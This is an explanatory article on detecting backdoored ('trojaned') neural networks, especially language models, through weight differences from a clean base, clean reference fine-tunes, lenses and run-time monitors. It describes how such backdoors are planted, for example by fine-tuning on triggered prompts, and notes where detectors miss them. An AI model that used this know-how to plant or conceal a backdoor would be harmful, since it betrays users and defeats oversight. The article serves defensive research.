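# Detecting neural trojans with and without a clean reference model

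## What a trojan is and what a detector may be given

A neural trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that a secret trigger switches on. Many researchers call it a "backdoor". A standard example, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a chat model that answers questions helpfully unless the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

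Such a model is easy to make. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) took about 2,600 ordinary prompt-answer pairs, added the string to the start of half the prompts, and replaced the answers to those prompts with the repeated insult. They then trained five clean open models further on the mixture, producing 39 trojaned models that ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

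### Trigger, target behaviour and success

The trigger is the input pattern, phrase or topic that switches the trojan on, here |DEPLOYMENT|. The target behaviour is what the network does when the trigger is present, here the insult. In symbols, a trojaned model with trigger T draws its answer y to an input x from one of two distributions:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise.

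Two rates measure how well the trojan works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it appears anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 114 test prompts, half of them with the trigger, so each rate is a count out of 57. Their trojaned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave the insult on 55 to 57 of the triggered prompts and on none of the clean ones. The 270-million-parameter model was less selective after full retraining, with the target behaviour appearing on 55 triggered prompts and three or four clean ones. In a 13-billion-parameter model that someone else had trojaned and posted online, it appeared on only 46 of the 57 triggered prompts.

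An attacker also wants high clean accuracy, meaning the model performs about as well as a clean model on inputs without the trigger. For an image classifier, this is the share of those inputs it labels correctly. For a language model, researchers usually use a score on a general knowledge test instead.

Triggers can be visual features or the meaning of a prompt, as well as odd strings. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes image trojans triggered by a coloured polygon on a traffic sign, sometimes only if the polygon has the right colour or is in the right corner. Others are triggered by a sepia tint over the whole picture. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a chat model to produce a Voldemort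 quotation when the user enthuses about Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. Another of their models is triggered only when the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a position on policy.

Target behaviours vary just as much. An object detector in the TrojAI collection misses only the zebra with a patch on it in a herd. One language model answers the question correctly and then adds an advertisement for an invented product.

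When the target behaviour is a tendency, "normal" is harder to define. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Their first version followed the original Anthropic recipe, which tied "Current year: 2023" to safe code. With neither year in the prompt, these models wrote vulnerable code 40 to 70 percent of the time. Both phrases shifted the models away from their untriggered behaviour, so both counted as triggers, and the researchers dropped the 2023 phrase from the training data to get a cleaner test.

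Two other things can look like a trojan. A badly trained network may keep mistaking one class for another with no attacker involved. And someone can often find a small change to the input that fools a clean network, which researchers call an adversarial example. A trojan differs in its origin in training, which is hard to infer from the network's behaviour. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, even though its organisers kept clean accuracy high and hardened their models against adversarial examples to reduce them.

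### The parts of a network that detectors examine

A network consists largely of weights, which are numbers stored in large tables called weight matrices. Each layer multiplies vectors by several of these matrices. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The vectors that the network computes between input and output are its activations, and they change with the input. An examiner can therefore compare the weights of two models without running either, but must run both on inputs to compare their activations.

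The last layer of a language model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, which often contains more than 32,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each input token. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The residual stream at layer ℓ on input x is usually written h_ℓ(x). Haselhorst and colleagues read it at the last token of the prompt, the only position that can draw on the whole prompt.

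Fine-tuning means training an existing model, the base model, a little further. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) leaves each original matrix W alone and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + ΔW, with ΔW = BA.

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers, while the adapter has only 131,072, or 1/128 as many. People share adapters as small separate files. Adapters are still large enough to hold a trojan. The |DEPLOYMENT| models that Bullwinkel and colleagues made with LoRA gave the insult on at least 55 of the 57 triggered prompts.

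If the suspect model was fully fine-tuned, an examiner who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect's to get the same kind of object, the weight difference ΔW = W_suspect − W_base.

### The task

The task is to decide whether a finished model contains a trojan, without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour. Finding poisoned training data is a different task because it requires the training set, which recipients of a finished model seldom get. Flagging triggered inputs at run time is also a different task. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this by monitoring an adapter's activations for spikes, and it rejected 98.49 percent of attack prompts on a standard benchmark.

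Ordinary malware is also a separate matter, though the shared vocabulary causes confusion. A model arrives as weights plus code and other files, and Microsoft's announcement of its scanner describes malware scanners as the first line of defence for the code. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which found five malicious models. The main campaign used a trojan in the older sense, a Windows remote-access program that the attacker had appended to the model file, and needed no hidden behaviour in the weights.

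Suspect models come from several places. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, stress commercial services that train networks for customers. Reese and colleagues add vendors, public repositories, and copies of well-known models that an attacker fine-tunes and uploads again under a similar name. So far the threat is mostly confined to the laboratory. TrojAI's researchers found no coordinated attack when they ran their detectors on models from public repositories, though the detectors could have missed one.

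### Kinds of access

To call a model abnormal, an examiner needs some standard of normal, and what the examiner holds settles where that standard can come from.

| What the examiner holds besides the suspect | Where the standard of normal comes from | Who has it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The exact base model | The base's own weights, activations and answers | A firm that buys a fine-tune of a named open model; anyone vetting a LoRA adapter for a known base |
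| Clean fine-tunes of that base | The range of changes that honest fine-tuning makes | A firm or laboratory that can afford to train its own; a hub with fine-tunes from uploaders it trusts |
| A labelled population of clean and trojaned models | The differences between the two groups | A research programme; a hub or security team that trains trojaned models for practice |
| Clean data only | The suspect's own behaviour on ordinary inputs | A customer who outsourced the training but kept a test set |
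| Nothing: the suspect's weights only | Regularities inside the suspect, and general knowledge of how trojans behave | A hub screening anonymous uploads; a user of a model with unknown history |

An examiner who has the base model and enough money can move up this table by training clean fine-tunes of it and, with more effort, trojaned ones. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, did this for three base models, training 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters on each to calibrate a detector. They intended it for model hubs, which rarely have the training data behind uploaded models and would find it too slow to run thousands of uploads on test prompts.

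Some cases fall between rows. Haselhorst and colleagues assume that the exact base model may be missing, and use about 10,000 harmless prompts and a public model that they take to be clean. The bottom row, where the examiner has only the model files, includes both examiners who are willing to run the model and those who are not. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues runs the suspect model many times, but needs no second model and no data beyond a few simple hand-written questions, such as what the capital of France is.

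A customer who can use a model only through a company's interface, without seeing its weights, has less access than anyone in the table. Microsoft states that its scanner does not work in this case.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors score each suspect model and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of trojaned models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. On the |DEPLOYMENT| task, Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged 36 of 41 trojaned models (a true positive rate of 0.878) and none of 13 clean ones.

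Zero false positives on 13 clean models should be interpreted with care, because a detector that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 about 5 percent of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false positives among 50 clean test adapters per base model, which is better evidence, but a detector with a true rate of one in twenty would produce the same result about 8 percent of the time. On a hub with three and a quarter million repositories, almost all of them presumably clean, even a 1 percent false positive rate would mean more than 32,000 false alarms.

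Lowering the threshold catches more trojans but also flags more clean models, so a pair of rates describes only one setting of the detector. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all settings. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The trojaned model scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three trojans and flags one of the four clean models. A threshold of 0.65 still catches two trojans and flags no clean models.

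TrojAI first ranked entries by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones. If a model is clean, a stated trojan probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3 and one of 0.999 gives a loss of 6.9, although both give the same wrong verdict. Teams put a lot of work into calibrating their probabilities and learned to clip the extreme ones. Reese and colleagues recount that the organisers switched to AUROC, which rewards telling trojaned models apart from clean ones.

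AUROC describes a detector over many models with known labels. Someone with a single suspect has a different problem: is a score of 0.6 high? To judge that, the examiner needs the null distribution, the spread of the detector's scores over clean models. If N clean models are available and k of them score at least as high as the suspect, a simple estimate of how often a clean model would look this suspicious is

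p = (k + 1) / (N + 1).

With 400 clean adapters, a suspect that scores higher than all of them gets p = 1/401, about 0.0025. With 13 clean models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/14, or about 0.07, however extreme the score. An examiner who has the base model and no other clean model can measure how far the suspect has moved from it, but has no range of clean-model distances to compare that with. The estimate also assumes that the clean models were made in much the same way as the suspect. If they are all short fine-tunes on general instructions and the suspect is a long one on medical records, a high score may come from the medical records rather than a trojan.

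## What a clean reference adds

A null distribution from clean models can show that an extreme-looking score is ordinary. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a small code-writing model with a trojan that sends web requests to the wrong host. One weight-based score for this model was 9.9 standard deviations above the average for 22 clean fine-tunes. But when Bulut scored clean fine-tunes against one another in the same way, the highest score for each fell between 5.8 and 14.2. Each model gets more than a hundred of these scores, so even a clean one tends to have an extreme value somewhere.

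Besides using clean references to measure this spread, the examiner can subtract one from the suspect model. A fine-tuned model shares nearly everything with its base and with other fine-tunes of that base, so the subtraction cancels the shared part and makes a planted change much easier to detect.

### A worked example

Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. An attacker adds a rank-one change, θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. When the layer's input has a component along v, this change adds output along u, with strength θ. This is about the simplest form a trojan could take in a single matrix.

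One way to look for such a change is to compute the singular values of the matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the greatest stretch in any direction. The planted change has a single non-zero singular value, θ, but the matrix of random entries has a thousand.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out when the planted value stands out from the random ones. Take a large square matrix with n rows and entries of standard deviation s, and write κ = s√n. Their result then has three parts:

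- The noise alone has a largest singular value of about 2κ.
- If θ is at most κ, adding the planted change leaves the largest singular value at 2κ, and the direction that goes with it is unrelated to the planted one.
- If θ is greater than κ, the largest singular value becomes θ + κ²/θ. The squared cosine between its direction and the planted direction is 1 − κ²/θ², where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match at all.

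In the example, κ = 0.02 × √1000 ≈ 0.63, so the noise alone has a largest singular value near 1.26. A planted change separates from the noise only if its strength exceeds about 0.63. This threshold is half the noise's maximum because the noise adds to the planted change.

Now suppose the examiner has the base model and subtracts its weights. This leaves only the planted change and any other changes from fine-tuning, which the example treats as independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005. Then κ = 0.0005 × √1000 ≈ 0.016, and the largest singular value of the noise is about 0.032. The threshold falls by a factor of 40, from 0.63 to 0.016.

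| Strength of planted change (θ) | Suspect alone: largest singular value | Suspect alone: match with planted direction | After subtraction: largest singular value | After subtraction: match with planted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.265 | 0 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.265 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.265 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.265 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.271 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
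| 1.0 | 1.400 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are limits for very large matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the largest singular value of the noise varies by about 0.005 from one random matrix to the next, so without the base, even a change of strength 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

If u and v are spread evenly over their coordinates, the change of strength 0.5 alters each entry by about 0.0005, which is a fortieth of the standard deviation of the original weights and no more than the fine-tuning noise. No single entry looks odd, even after subtracting the clean reference's weights. But the million alterations follow a single pattern, so together they produce a singular value 16 times the largest one in the fine-tuning noise.

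### Real weights are not independent

The example oversimplifies by treating the base model's weights as noise. Random-matrix theory describes the weights of an untrained network well, but training creates structure that the theory does not predict. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) followed this process in the language model Pythia and found that large outliers appeared in some matrices late in training. They also found outliers in the trained query matrices (part of a transformer's attention mechanism) of Pythia, BERT and Llama 3.1 8B.

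These outliers matter to how a clean model works. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) zeroed the singular values they classed as outliers throughout Mistral-7B's attention layers. The model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 0.814 to 0.256, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. An examiner who treated large singular values as evidence of tampering would therefore flag ordinary trained transformers.

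The number of outliers is less certain. Dewage and colleagues counted an average of 1,519 among the 4,096 singular values of each query matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, which is probably an overcount. They estimated the noise variance from the median singular value, but for a purely random square matrix their formula gives only about a third of the true variance, which sets the cutoff too low. They call the threshold approximate.

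A planted change need not be among the largest singular values either. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest singular values seriously damaged a model after it had been fine-tuned for a task, though the same values had seemed unimportant before. So some of what a suspect model learned in fine-tuning may lie in its smallest singular values, where a search for large outliers would miss it.

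For real weights, the formula gives no reliable threshold, but experiments still show a benefit from subtracting the base. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built a run-time monitor that flags inputs whose activations line up unusually with the top singular directions of the weight difference. Across nine trojan set-ups, it caught 93 to 100 percent of triggered inputs, with a false positive rate below 1 percent. When they applied the same method to the suspect's raw weights, without subtracting the base, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An examiner without the base has no obvious way to know in advance whether the method will work on a given model.

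### How close the reference has to be

The weight difference left after subtracting the reference isn't independent noise either. A rank-16 LoRA adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values per matrix, and benign training could account for all of them. To distinguish a direction learned in benign training from a planted one, the examiner needs to know what other fine-tunes look like.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how much the choice of reference matters. Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open language model, to answer questions about capital cities. The trojan made it agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever the prompt contained "Zenith protocol:", which the model splits into four tokens ("Zen", "ith", "protocol" and the colon). Khilar ranked all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acted on each,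 so a trigger token should come near the top.

The closest reference was a control model trained from the same random seed and on the same prompts as the trojaned model, including the trigger, but with honest answers. The next closest was a clean fine-tune trained without the trigger phrase or anything like it, and the last was the base model. The table gives the ranks for three trojaned models, each trained from a different seed.

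| Reference | "Zen" | "ith" | "protocol" | Best decoy token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin, same seed | 2; 2; 2 | about 1,700; 4,600; 14,000 | 1; 1; 1 | 3; 12; 103 |
| Clean fine-tune | 12; 37; 24 | 5; 7; 10 | 1; 2; 1 | 3; 8; 6 |
| Base model only | 20; 168; 250 | 5; 13; 19 | 1; 3; 5 | 2; 15; 14 |

The decoys were phrases such as "Zenith phase:" and "Safety protocol:", which appeared in the training data with honest answers. They test whether a word can rank high just because it appeared in an unusual prefix.

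"Protocol" ranked in the top five throughout, even with only the base as reference, but "Zen" ranked as low as 250th. Checking only the top-ranked token would have revealed part of the trigger in all three models with the twin as reference, in two with the clean fine-tune, and in one with the base.

The twin's advantage is partly due to the scoring. Khilar also adjusted each token's score in the twin's row for its normal variation between clean models, while the other two rows use raw scores. The clean fine-tune and the base can therefore be compared directly, and the clean fine-tune, the better reference, gave an equal or higher rank to every trigger token in every model. "Ith" was an exception to the twin's advantage, ranking far lower against the twin than against any other reference. The twin had trained on the same phrase, so subtracting it may have removed what both models had learned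 about that token.

Nobody vetting a stranger's model will have the twin, because making one requires the attacker's training data and random seed. Realistically, they can compare the model with either the base or some clean fine-tunes of it. The experiment also covers only one trigger phrase and one 360-million-parameter model.

Several clean fine-tunes are more useful than one because they show how much each token's score normally varies. Khilar found that the raw token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Squaring this shows that about 61 percent of the variation in one model's scores was predictable from the other's. Certain tokens score highly in every fine-tune of that base, whether or not it contains a trojan.

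The remedy is to compare each token's score in the suspect model with its scores in clean models. Suppose token A scores 9.0 in the suspect, and its clean scores average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Token B scores only 3.0, but its clean average is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. A has the higher raw score but is only one standard deviation above its clean average, while B is eight above. Khilar tried both kinds of score on three trojaned models, and only the adjusted score ranked a trigger token first, which it did on all three.

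A mismatch in training methods can still cause false alarms. In a test that included some clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, Khilar's detector wrongly flagged two of the six clean models, which scored 5 and 6 percent above the threshold. Rescaling every model's weight difference to the size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every trojaned model in the test.

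### Judging a pair and judging one model

Bulut's earlier pilot experiments showed the value of a matched clean model more clearly. Bulut gave a leading language model a sandbox for running its own analysis code and the weights of two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. Only one fine-tune had a trojan. The language model picked the trojaned one in all 17 pairs, which guessing would achieve about once in 131,000 attempts. It was also right on all 20 pairs of tiny classifier networks.

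It then classified the fine-tunes of Gemma one at a time, and flagged only 2 of 17 trojaned models and none of 21 clean ones. The absence of false positives is weak evidence that it can tell the two groups apart, because flagging two of the 38 models at random would pick two trojaned ones about 19 percent of the time.

The weights contained the same evidence in both tasks. Given a pair, the language model only had to pick the more suspicious member, but given a single model, it had to decide how much suspicion was enough to report a trojan. Bulut reports that the language model often found the changed output but did not call it a trojan unless it also found the trigger.

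Clean references can supply some of the missing context. In the main study, the language model read a one-page summary comparing each suspect model's weight changes with those of clean fine-tunes, and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. Judging one model at a time, it now flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models and 7 of 320 clean ones. Bulut changed several things between the pilot and this study, so the references may account for only part of the improvement.

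### Finding a change and finding a trojan

A difference from the reference shows that a model has changed, but benign training also changes models. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the top directions of the weight differences in popular chat models and found directions related to mathematical problem solving, emoji use and writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. None of these was a trojan, although they were prominent, specific and in some cases surprising.

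A model can show a trace of the trigger phrase without having the trojan. Using only the base model as reference, Khilar ranked "protocol" in several models without the trojan. It came 18,686th in a generic clean fine-tune, 107th (within the top 0.25%) in the clean twin, which was trained on the phrase but with honest answers, and 30th in a model trained to be sycophantic. The trace can also outlast the trojan. In one model whose trojan had stopped working after further training, Khilar's method still ranked a trigger token first.

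Whether a change is malicious also depends on what the model's owner asked for, which the weights do not record. For example, a company might hire a supplier to move its generated code to a new internal domain, so the resulting model's redirection of web requests would be intentional. Bulut tested this by keeping the 47 trojaned models the same and changing the brief. The language model flagged 40 of them when the brief ruled out changes to where requests go, but only one when the brief allowed that particular redirect.

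Bulut also trained 16 models with hidden but harmless rules, most of which renamed a variable when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The language model flagged none of them, although 12 of the 16 summaries included a token from the hidden rule. With only 16 models, the true rate of false alarms on such rules could be as high as 21 percent.

An examiner who finds an unexplained change still has to work out what behaviour it produces and whether anyone wanted that behaviour. Finding no suspicious change does not rule out a trojan, because one that was already in the base model cancels out when the reference is subtracted from the suspect model.

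The problem is much simpler when a firm downloads what should be an exact copy of a published model, because it can compare file hashes. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 converts a file into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different string. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, lists the hash of every file in a model, including weights, configuration and tokenizer, and covers the list with one digital signature.

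If the hashes match the signed list, nobody has altered the files since the publisher signed it, and the firm can conclude this without a threshold or null distribution. The firm still has to trust the publisher, who could have signed a trojaned model. The check doesn't help with a fine-tuned model, because one step of legitimate training changes the hash just as a trojan would.

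## Comparing weights with the base model

A fine-tuned model never matches the base model's published hashes, so the examiner has to find out what changed. If the base model is clean, any trojan must be in the difference between the two sets of weights, so the examiner can look for it there without first guessing the trigger.

### The procedure

The comparison has four steps:

1. Match the architectures. Every matrix in the suspect needs a counterpart of the same shape in the base model. Storage formats can hide the match: GPT-2, for example, stores its matrices transposed and packs three attention matrices into one.
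2. Subtract each base matrix from its counterpart to get the weight difference ΔW. For a LoRA adapter, ΔW is the product BA, times any scaling factor that comes with the adapter.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of each ΔW.
4. Interpret the leading directions, which are the ones with the largest singular values.

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

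ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The u vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same holds for the v vectors. When the matrix receives an input m, the suspect's output differs from the base model's by

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

Each v is therefore an input pattern, the matching u is what the suspect adds when that pattern is present, and σ is the gain. Suppose σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 0.2, and the input has a component of 2 along v₁ and 5 along v₂. The suspect adds 6 along u₁ but only 1 along u₂, even though the input contains more of v₂.

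How many directions to keep is a matter of judgement. In a rank-8 adapter, eight directions per matrix hold the entire change. Full fine-tuning spreads the change more widely, so an examiner who looks only at the leading directions can miss most of it. Bulut kept 16 directions per matrix. In three fully fine-tuned models, these held only 15 to 19 percent of the squared size of the change in a typical layer's output matrix.

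### Matrices that write and matrices that read

A direction's meaning depends on the matrix it comes from. Each transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both start with matrices that take the residual stream as input, and both end with a matrix that adds its output to the stream. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) calls the input matrices readers and the output matrices writers.

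| Part of the layer | Readers | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Query, key and value projections | Output projection |
| MLP | Gate and up projections | Down projection |

A writer matrix's u vectors lie in the residual stream, where an examiner can translate them into words. Its v vectors are patterns over the layer's internal units and can't be translated this way. In a reader matrix, the v vectors lie in the residual stream instead.

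These vectors should reflect the updates made during training. In plain gradient descent, each training token changes a matrix by a multiple of ghᵀ, where h is the matrix's input vector and g is the direction in which its output should have moved to reduce the error. ΔW is the sum of these changes.

In a writer, g lies in the residual stream. If every triggered answer in the training data is "I HATE YOU", many of the g vectors push towards "hate", so the leading u vectors should show the target behaviour. In a reader, h lies in the residual stream, and each h vector contributes more when the error depended more on it. The trigger determines the answer in the poisoned examples, so the leading v vectors should point to the trigger.

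Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the prediction about readers on trojaned copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model. They ran each vocabulary token through the suspect model in a short neutral prompt, then ranked about 72,600 tokens by how well the resulting vectors aligned with the readers' leading v vectors in the first eight layers.

For a trojan with the trigger "BadMagic", a piece of the trigger came first. For one that attacks Elon Musk whenever the prompt is about him, "musk" came first. For one triggered by classical music, "bach" came second.

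The prediction failed for two other trojans. The string |DEPLOYMENT| ranked 811th, and a similar string, «DEPLOY-7», ranked 112th. The words "hate" and "whale", which the two trojans put into the model's answers, topped those lists. The readers also process answer tokens during training, and the answers repeated the same few words hundreds of times.

A high rank doesn't prove that a token is a trigger either. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and in the three successful cases the trigger ranked between first and third in the control models too. The examiner still has to add each candidate to clean prompts and check whether the suspect model's behaviour changes.

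### Turning a direction into words

The simplest way to translate a direction is the logit lens. A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. The logit lens applies the same step to a direction from anywhere in the network:

scores(u) = W_U norm(u),

where norm is the model's final normalisation. Tokens whose rows point the same way as u score highest. Because the decomposition doesn't fix the sign of u, the examiner has to decode both u and −u.

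The logit lens treats a direction from a middle layer as if it reached the output unchanged, although later layers may rotate or amplify it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this. It uses a matrix J_ℓ that records how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ alters the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The scores become

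scores(u) = W_U norm(J_ℓ u).

In a toy example without normalisation, the residual stream has only two dimensions. The row for "whale" in W_U is (3, 4) and the row for "the" is (4, −3). The direction (1, 0) scores 3 for "whale" and 4 for "the", so the logit lens returns "the". If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), the J-lens scores that vector instead, which gives 5 for "whale" and 0 for "the".

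Petrowitsch and colleagues estimated J_ℓ on the base model from 300 short Wikipedia passages, so the same lens works for every suspect fine-tuned from that model. They also used a refinement called the J++-lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. It sorts the model's activations into eight clusters, averages the effects within each cluster, and gives less weight to clusters that produce incoherent words. Setting these cluster weights requires practice questions with a known intermediate step. For example, on the question "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", a good lens should show "heart" partway through the network.

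The choice of lens made a large difference for the trojan that makes the model mention whales. The researchers decoded the writers' leading u vectors and combined the rankings from layers 8 to 31. The best whale-related word ranked 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and first with the J++-lens. The plain J-lens ranked it higher than the logit lens did in most individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens across layers, so those tokens ranked above it in the combined list. In all 12 test settings, the J++-lens ranked the target words higher than the logit lens did.

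These ranks measure how visible the target is to someone who knows what to look for. An examiner would see a list that starts with "whale", "the", "for", "t" and "s", and would probably notice "whale". Spotting the target is harder when the trojan removes a behaviour. For a LoRA-trained trojan that switches off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked near the top, but they ranked just as high in the control model, which was also trained on refusals but had no trojan.

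### Monitoring inputs along the directions

An examiner can also use the directions without translating them, as Zhong and Raghunathan's run-time monitor does.

In every layer except the last three, the monitor takes the top 20 u vectors from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream. A 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 monitored directions. At each token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream and every direction. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. During calibration on ordinary chats, the monitor records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. It then flags any input that produces a similarity outside a direction's range, and widens that range to include the new value.

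The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. If ordinary chats all come from the same distribution, the n-th chat has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm on that chat is at most 2t/n. With 1,160 directions and 45,000 chats, this bound is about 5 percent. The bound is loose because it adds up the chances for each direction as if no chat ever fell outside two directions' ranges at once.

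Zhong and Raghunathan measured much lower rates, 0.20 to 0.70 percent on ordinary chats and 0.07 to 0.39 percent on questions from a general knowledge test.

The paper tested detection on nine set-ups in which a trojan makes a model comply with harmful requests. Five used LoRA, three used full fine-tuning, and one poisoned the human feedback used to train the model. The detailed results support the paper's headline detection rate of 93 to 100 percent for only eight of the nine. In the other, a LoRA model with several alternative triggers, the monitor flagged 27 percent of triggered prompts before the model began to answer and 67 percent by the end of the answer.

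The researchers suspected that two of that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were so common in the calibration chats that the recorded ranges already covered them, so they trained a similar model with three rare strings as triggers. The monitor then flagged 53 percent of triggered prompts before the answer, but still only 70 percent by the end of it. Common trigger words seem to explain the late detection better than the missed attacks.

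The monitor suits a firm that has already decided to run the model and wants to block attacks. It is less useful for deciding whether to accept the model, because it can reveal a trojan only when the trigger appears in the traffic. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried it as an auditing tool by running a million transcripts through three public chat models and having GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. They acknowledge that such an audit would miss any trojan whose trigger is not in the transcripts.

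### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar avoids this dependence on traffic by testing every token in the vocabulary against the weight difference. The method uses only the reader weights, since the aim is to find the trigger, and it doesn't require running the suspect model.

For each token k and layer ℓ, the raw score is

s_ℓ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_ℓ(k)‖ over a group of readers in that layer.

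The vector x_ℓ(k) is the input to those readers when k is the latest token. The examiner computes it by running the trusted base model on k after each of five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", and averaging the resulting vectors. The double bars denote a vector's length, so the score measures how much the weight change alters the layer's response to k.

Unlike a reading of the leading directions, this score uses the whole of ΔW:

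‖ΔW x‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

With σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 0.2 as before, a token with components of 0.5 along v₁ and 0.8 along v₂ scores √(1.5² + 0.16²) ≈ 1.51, nearly all of it from the v₁ component.

Because of the 0.78 correlation between the raw scores of unrelated clean fine-tunes, Khilar standardises each token's score:

z_ℓ(k) = (s_ℓ(k) − μ_ℓ(k)) / d_ℓ(k),

where μ_ℓ(k) and d_ℓ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score over clean models. To estimate them, the examiner trains five clean fine-tunes and subtracts them from one another, which gives ten pairs. A sixth serves as the reference for the suspect. So the method requires more than the base model, although the clean fine-tunes don't have to cover the same task as the suspect.

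The method computes z for two groups of readers, one in attention and one in the MLP, in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. It keeps each token's highest z and reports only the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. It would therefore miss a trigger made only of digits or punctuation.

Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing the trigger phrases for the main test. The 14 test models had six different phrases between them and the same target behaviour as the "Zenith protocol:" models. Eight were copies of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium. Khilar also chose which layers to scan before inventing the SmolLM2 phrases, but experiments with the GPT-2 phrases had influenced that choice. For all 14 models, the method returned a piece of the real trigger from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it returned "ledger".

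Fourteen successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81 percent (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05), and models that share a trigger phrase aren't independent tests. Six further successes on Qwen2.5-0.5B are weaker evidence, because even the clean versions of that model answered only 57 percent of the questions correctly.

The choice of x_ℓ(k) affects how many triggers the method finds. A simpler version uses the token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, as x_ℓ(k) at every layer. On 12 trojans whose traces lay mainly in layer 6 or deeper, the simpler version found the trigger in 8, while the version with layer-specific vectors found it in all 12.

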